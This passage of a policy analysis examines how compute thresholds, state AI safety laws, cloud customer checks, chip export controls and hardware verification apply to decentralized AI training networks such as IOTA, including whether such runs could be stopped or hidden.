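Responsibility could also be hard to enforce over time. In the EU, the provider of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing the model's risks as long as it is in use. If Covenant-72B had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the team that trained it would presumably have remained responsible for it after leaving Bittensor, while the new owners of the subnet would have had no duties toward it.

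The difficult case is a network that has no coordinator and releases its weights anonymously. Its total compute would count toward the threshold just as a company's would, but the Commission would have nobody to contact. No existing network fits this description.

### What a small company would have to do

Even if a run had a clear developer, most of SB 53 would not apply to a small company. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The more demanding duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their assessments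 of catastrophic risk, and regularly inform the state about risks from models they use internally.

The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers, so a small company that failed to report an incident would not face them. New York makes a similar distinction, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All frontier developers there must report critical incidents within 72 hours, but only those above $500 million have to register with the state and publish a framework.

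Macrocosmos's revenue is presumably far below $500 million. Its miners' revenue would not be added, because miners are independent and only companies under common control count as affiliates. A company could cross 10^26 FLOP without high revenue. At Orion's chip price, renting the chips would cost about $310 million before any loss of efficiency, and the company could raise that from investors or pay its miners in tokens.

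In SB 53, California's legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. For now, the revenue test would exempt a network like IOTA from more of the law than its lack of a data center would. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models don't depend on revenue, so Macrocosmos would face much stricter rules there.

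### Could anyone stop a run?

Kryś and colleagues worry about losing the ability to shut down a dangerous model. Publishing a model's weights already makes shutting it down harder, but running a large model for many users still takes specialized chips, usually in large clusters that a government can act against. On a true peer-to-peer network, people might train and run a model with no obvious point where anyone could intervene. Kryś and colleagues report that developers of decentralized AI recognize this as the "no off-switch" problem and have no clear solution.

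Macrocosmos could still stop an IOTA training run by turning off the orchestrator. In the design that Quinque and colleagues describe, the orchestrator assigns the layers and triggers every stage of the cycle, including validation. Participants' data goes into a shared database so that the movement of information is easy to trace. Miners, validators and Bittensor handle the rest. Without the orchestrator, new miners would get no layers and nobody would start the next merge, so the run would stall within one cycle.

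A court order to one company could therefore stop an IOTA run, if the company was in the court's jurisdiction. But the miners would still have their parts of the model, and someone who collected all the parts could continue training with a new orchestrator. Once the weights are public, turning off the orchestrator doesn't stop people from using the model.

Macrocosmos could later hand the orchestrator's work to the miners. It has a practical reason to wait, because it relies on its central view of the network to catch cheating miners. SB 53 wouldn't prevent the change, since it doesn't require developers to be able to stop a training run.

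### Dean Ball's case against thresholds

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in 2024 that decentralized training would undermine compute thresholds. His essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, uses "decentralized" to mean any training across several data centers, including training by a single company.

Ball already doubted thresholds for other reasons. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed limit covers more small developers. Lawmakers can raise the limit to spare them, but developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so capable models then fall below the higher limit. Ball gives the example of GPT-4, which 8-billion-parameter models matched on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. Decentralized training adds another difficulty because a developer could hide how much compute it uses by dividing the work among facilities.

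Splitting a training run as Ball describes defeats rules that count compute separately for each facility or cloud customer. It doesn't change a model's total training compute, so a developer above 10^26 FLOP still breaks the law if it doesn't report the run, but the government is less able to find out. Ball is not very worried that leading companies would hide their runs, and he accepts that thresholds are a reasonable way to pick out the models of the few largest developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similarly modest case for thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely.

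The argument from efficiency is stronger than the one from location. The same article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the 100-billion-parameter model, if trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP about 28 months from now, would match what 10^25 FLOP achieves today and still be legally below the limit.

Efficiency is already a problem for compute thresholds at the frontier, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models stayed at or below 10^26 FLOP. Under California's SB 53, a single model above that limit makes a company a frontier developer, as Grok 4 does for xAI, but the required reports and risk assessments cover only the models above it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider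 whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

Outsiders could estimate the size of an IOTA run more easily than that of a private run at a large company, because open networks have to advertise for miners and Bittensor's payments are on a public blockchain. A single owner who quietly spreads a run over many sites is a much harder problem for a regulator.

### Registering smaller clusters

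*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) finds through modeling that developers could train above existing compute thresholds on hardware below proposed registration limits, but at a steeply rising cost. It recommends countermeasures including protected channels for whistleblowers, forensic accounting, chip tracking, and cluster limits that account for memory as well as speed.

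Registration requires the owner of a cluster above a certain size to tell the government about it and, in stricter proposals, to accept monitoring. Lowering that size would bring in smaller clusters that might each be part of a larger run. Adding a memory threshold would bring in clusters that can hold a large model, or a large part of one, even if their chips are slow.

A lower limit affects more ordinary owners. The 2023 order's figure of about 100,000 H100s applied to very few sites. Ball notes that most universities have a few hundred GPUs at most, so a limit in the hundreds would begin to cover them, along with many small companies that have never trained a large model. A limit that covered everyone who contributes to an open network would have to include single A100s and even Macs.

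*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's broader objection that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all such computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. This is a good argument against registering laptops, but it is less convincing for clusters with hundreds of data-center chips, which are mostly owned by institutions that already keep records of expensive equipment. Registration could work for those clusters without too much burden, while for an open network it would be simpler to put the duty on whoever runs the orchestrator.

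### The case for letting it grow

Strict rules could also suppress the benefits of decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues think cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from depending on a few powerful AI companies. They also think owners of private conversations, car data or camera recordings might let a model learn from that data if it never left their own machines, and that countries could cooperate on a model without sending data abroad.

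IOTA offers only part of this. It lets people with modest hardware take part, but the miners on the first stage read from a common dataset, so it isn't designed to keep data private. Its effect on concentrated power is also limited while one company controls the orchestrator. That central control makes IOTA easy to regulate but a weaker alternative to the large AI companies, and a network without it would be harder to hold responsible. Large companies can adopt the same training methods, as Kryś and colleagues point out, and they have far more chips.

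Kryś and colleagues propose judging decentralization by its marginal risk, without taking a position on whether it is good overall. Marginal risk is the harm a decentralized model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. By that test, the networks have added very little risk so far, because anyone can download open-weight models much stronger than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind and defenses keep up. The risk would grow if the companies that now publish strong models stopped doing so, because a network might then be the only source of new open weights.

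## Can cloud customer checks and chip export controls reach an open network?

A compute threshold is of little use if the regulator doesn't know about the training run. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would get that information from companies that rent out chips, while export controls try to keep advanced chips from certain buyers. Both act on the hardware supplier, who on IOTA may be a cloud company or an individual with a Mac.

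### What a cloud provider would check

A KYC check could cover a customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose as well as its name, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Providers' billing records also show how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were networked. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. Providers could do this without seeing the customer's data or code. But one provider's records don't show what the customer rents from others or runs on its own machines.

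### The rules in December 2026

American cloud providers do not appear to have any general duty of this kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. The identification requirement is based on a 2021 order and could survive, but the department does not seem to have issued a final rule. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). They would have had less reason to propose it if reporting were already compulsory.

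The department's guidance of May 2025 is narrower. Under it, a company may need a license to supply advanced chips, or cloud access to them, if it knows that the customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The department also listed warning signs, but a provider that knows little about the model has little information to check against them.

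Export law otherwise had a gap for chips rented remotely, because in January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat cloud computing as an export (Crowell & Moring, 2026). That month the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote use of controlled chips. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

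The bureau has since acted without the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, that requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will supply a significant amount of compute to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. If a data center abroad later takes on such a customer, it needs a license at that point.

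Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. For a single chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. The limit is therefore about 2,400 A100s, or 760 of the faster H100s. At the efficiency Orion-100B achieved, 2,400 A100s could do 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

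This is the closest thing to a KYC rule the United States now has, but it screens for Chinese customers, not large training runs. It is also tied to exports, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would matter most in that case.

### Three ways to train on IOTA

In a run like Orion-100B, Macrocosmos rents chips from cloud companies, and each of them can run customer checks on Macrocosmos. If the five data centers had equal shares, each ran about ten A100s for two days. All 48 together came to 2% of the November limit, and such an order wouldn't stand out. A cloud company also can't easily tell whether Macrocosmos is training a model for itself or for someone else.

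Macrocosmos offers customers two ways to run a training job. In the managed option, the customer describes the job and Macrocosmos carries it out, so the company would learn who is paying and roughly what the model is for. In the other, the customer builds IOTA into its own software and runs its own jobs, and Macrocosmos might learn much less. Either way, the underlying cloud companies deal with Macrocosmos and may never learn who the customer is. The November rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so using an intermediary doesn't exempt a Chinese customer. But the duty to get a license depends on what the supplier knows, and Macrocosmos may be the only company that knows who the customer is. A KYC law meant to cover this arrangement would have to apply to companies that resell or coordinate compute as well as to those that own it.

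A home computer that joins directly has no cloud provider to run customer checks. Macrocosmos could require its miners to identify themselves, but participation would then no longer be permissionless. Without that requirement, it would see a cryptographic key and an internet address, and neither reliably shows who a miner is or which country the machine is in. Cryptocurrency exchanges often identify people who turn tokens into ordinary money, so investigators might trace some miners afterwards.

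Even a complete list of miners wouldn't show who commissioned the model. Someone who lends a Mac for a few tokens has no say in what the network trains and, on IOTA, holds only a few of the model's layers. A regulator worried about a dangerous model needs to know who the customer is, or who starts the run. The miners' identities matter for sanctions law, since paying someone in North Korea can be illegal whatever the model is for.

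### Splitting a run among providers

Compute structuring means dividing a training run among several providers so that no part reaches a reporting limit. Each provider sees an ordinary customer with a modest job. Low-communication training makes this more practical because the parts can run for long stretches without exchanging data. Kryś and colleagues think that investigators might recognize the parts from the internet addresses they contact and how much data they exchange, but that this will be hard unless providers share information. A developer could also disguise the pattern. Kryś and colleagues warn that work on know-your-customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly to address the risk.

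Software can help detect AI training to some extent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that detected it with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Their accuracy falls when a run spans several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to hide their activity.

The November rule deals with one version of the problem by counting "linked data centers", sites networked to share work as a single whole, together. Orion's five data centers might fit that description during a run, but they got their work from one orchestrator, and each cloud company knew only its own part. The 10,000 A100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP would have a combined TPP about four times the limit, but someone would have to total it across the sites.

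Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both study compute governance, told Transformer in March 2025 that such fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity for frontier training, even counting all their sites, so a government could follow their chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Companies that rent out chips already know who their large customers are. Sharing that information through a government program would expose a customer who had split a job among several of these companies. Building many sites in secret would also be difficult because connecting them takes large, visible fiber projects.

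This is convincing for distributed training by a large company, but weaker for home computers, whose owners buy one graphics card at a time and use the internet connection they already have. The 330 machines in the Pluralis run averaged about 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s each. At that speed, a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would take 51,000 machines, and one as large as Grok 4's would take 2.5 million, not counting any extra losses at that scale. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. A network of small owners could therefore conceivably cross the EU threshold without any large chip purchase, but it would still be too small for a frontier training run.

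It could hardly do so in secret, because somebody would have to recruit 51,000 owners, and on IOTA the orchestrator would keep track of every machine. Heim and Pilz's optimism seems justified for a network like this, but the useful records would come from the network rather than from chip sellers or cloud companies. The Transformer article adds that a shift to reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder, since reinforcement learning might not require the large sites and fiber links that make training easy to spot.

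### Which chips the export controls cover

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The controls depend on a chip's performance, its destination and who owns the buyer. Guidance from June 2026 confirms that the license requirement also applies to companies outside China whose ultimate parent is in China (summarized in Holland & Knight, 2026).

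Since October 2023 the main performance limit has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, is just above it. So is the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia made a slightly slower version of the 4090 for China. Most cheaper gaming cards are below 4,800, and the AI chip controls generally don't cover them because they are not meant for data centers. Macs are far below the limit. Broad embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea still restrict exports of ordinary computers.

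The controls on China also loosened in one respect in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip licenses with case-by-case review. The change covers chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is about three times as fast as the A100, so the A100 presumably qualifies too. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers. The text in the Federal Register (2026) also requires the buyer to run KYC checks to stop unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

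### Do the controls lose their force?

Decentralized training makes older and weaker chips more useful. Orion ran on A100s, and most of the machines in the Pluralis run had consumer cards. Export controls assume that a restricted buyer can't make up for missing chips by combining weaker ones, but include no way to check this, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The original 2022 rule also included a test of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links, and the bureau dropped the test a year later. Training methods that tolerate slow connections would have weakened it further.

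TPP measures only arithmetic, so the RTX 4090 scores higher than an A100 despite having less than a third of the memory. Kryś and colleagues suggest paying more attention to memory speed and to the networking inside a single machine, which both still matter when the links between machines are slow.

An open network also makes borders matter less. A miner in China could contribute with a legally bought gaming card, and the chip rules don't cover this. If the network publishes the finished weights, a Chinese company can use them whether or not anyone in China helped train them. That is true of any open-weight model, so the network adds little to Chinese access for now. A Chinese company could get around the controls more directly by commissioning a training run on foreign chips. The November rule might apply if those chips were in data centers and above the limit, but it refers to companies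 and their headquarters, and an anonymous group on a blockchain has no company or headquarters.

The *Remote Access Security Act* might go further. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives passed defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction in another place. An orchestrator abroad that gives work to an American's A100 could plausibly meet that definition. Baker McKenzie notes that the government would first have to decide that the use might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That seems unlikely for today's small runs. In 2025, on the law firm Paul, Weiss' podcast *Decentralizing AI*, Anna Gressel asked how the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would apply to a truly decentralized frontier run. The November rule has formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, but her question applies just as well to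 its replacement.

Decentralized training doesn't reduce the number of chips that a large model needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant. Matching Grok 4 would take half a million A100s, and losses from averaging so many copies of the model could push that into the millions. Spreading a run over many sites helps a developer that lacks enough power or space in one place, but it makes a country's chip shortage worse. The January change in licensing probably matters more to China than decentralized training does, since a few thousand H200s in one building would be faster than the largest decentralized network that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025.

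### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and each change of ownership. It could show that someone was collecting chips through many small purchases, which separate companies' sales records might miss. It would work best for new data-center chips, because very few companies make them. For chips already sold, the government would have to rely on owners to register them, and those who had smuggled their chips would not. Including gaming cards would mean keeping records on millions of people, most of whom only play games.

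Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. Slow connections make the estimate less precise, but they can't make a distant chip look near. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification.

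Such a check could catch A100s or H100s that smugglers had moved to China. But older chips may lack a well-protected key, and their owners would have to install the software and keep it running. A chip's location also doesn't show what it is being used for. All 48 of Orion's chips were in the United States, so they would have passed no matter who had ordered the model.

Meters built into chips could count the operations each chip performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the necessary hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Networks that run on older machines would be among the last to have such meters.

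### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. It ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5.

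Supporters of decentralized AI saw this as support for their case. Jake Brukhman, founder of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, called the episode a warning about centralized control and named Prime Intellect and Pluralis among the alternatives, according to MyToken's *Decentralized AI Networks Emerge as Counterweight to Government Control Over Frontier Models*. Brukhman has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is partly right. Customers abroad lost a service overnight because one company controlled it, and people who run a published model on their own machines can't lose it that way.

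However, publishing the weights is enough to give them that protection, and companies can also publish the weights of models trained in ordinary data centers. Decentralized training would help only if governments also stopped companies from training or releasing open models. Even then, IOTA would be vulnerable, because the department could send Macrocosmos the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic.
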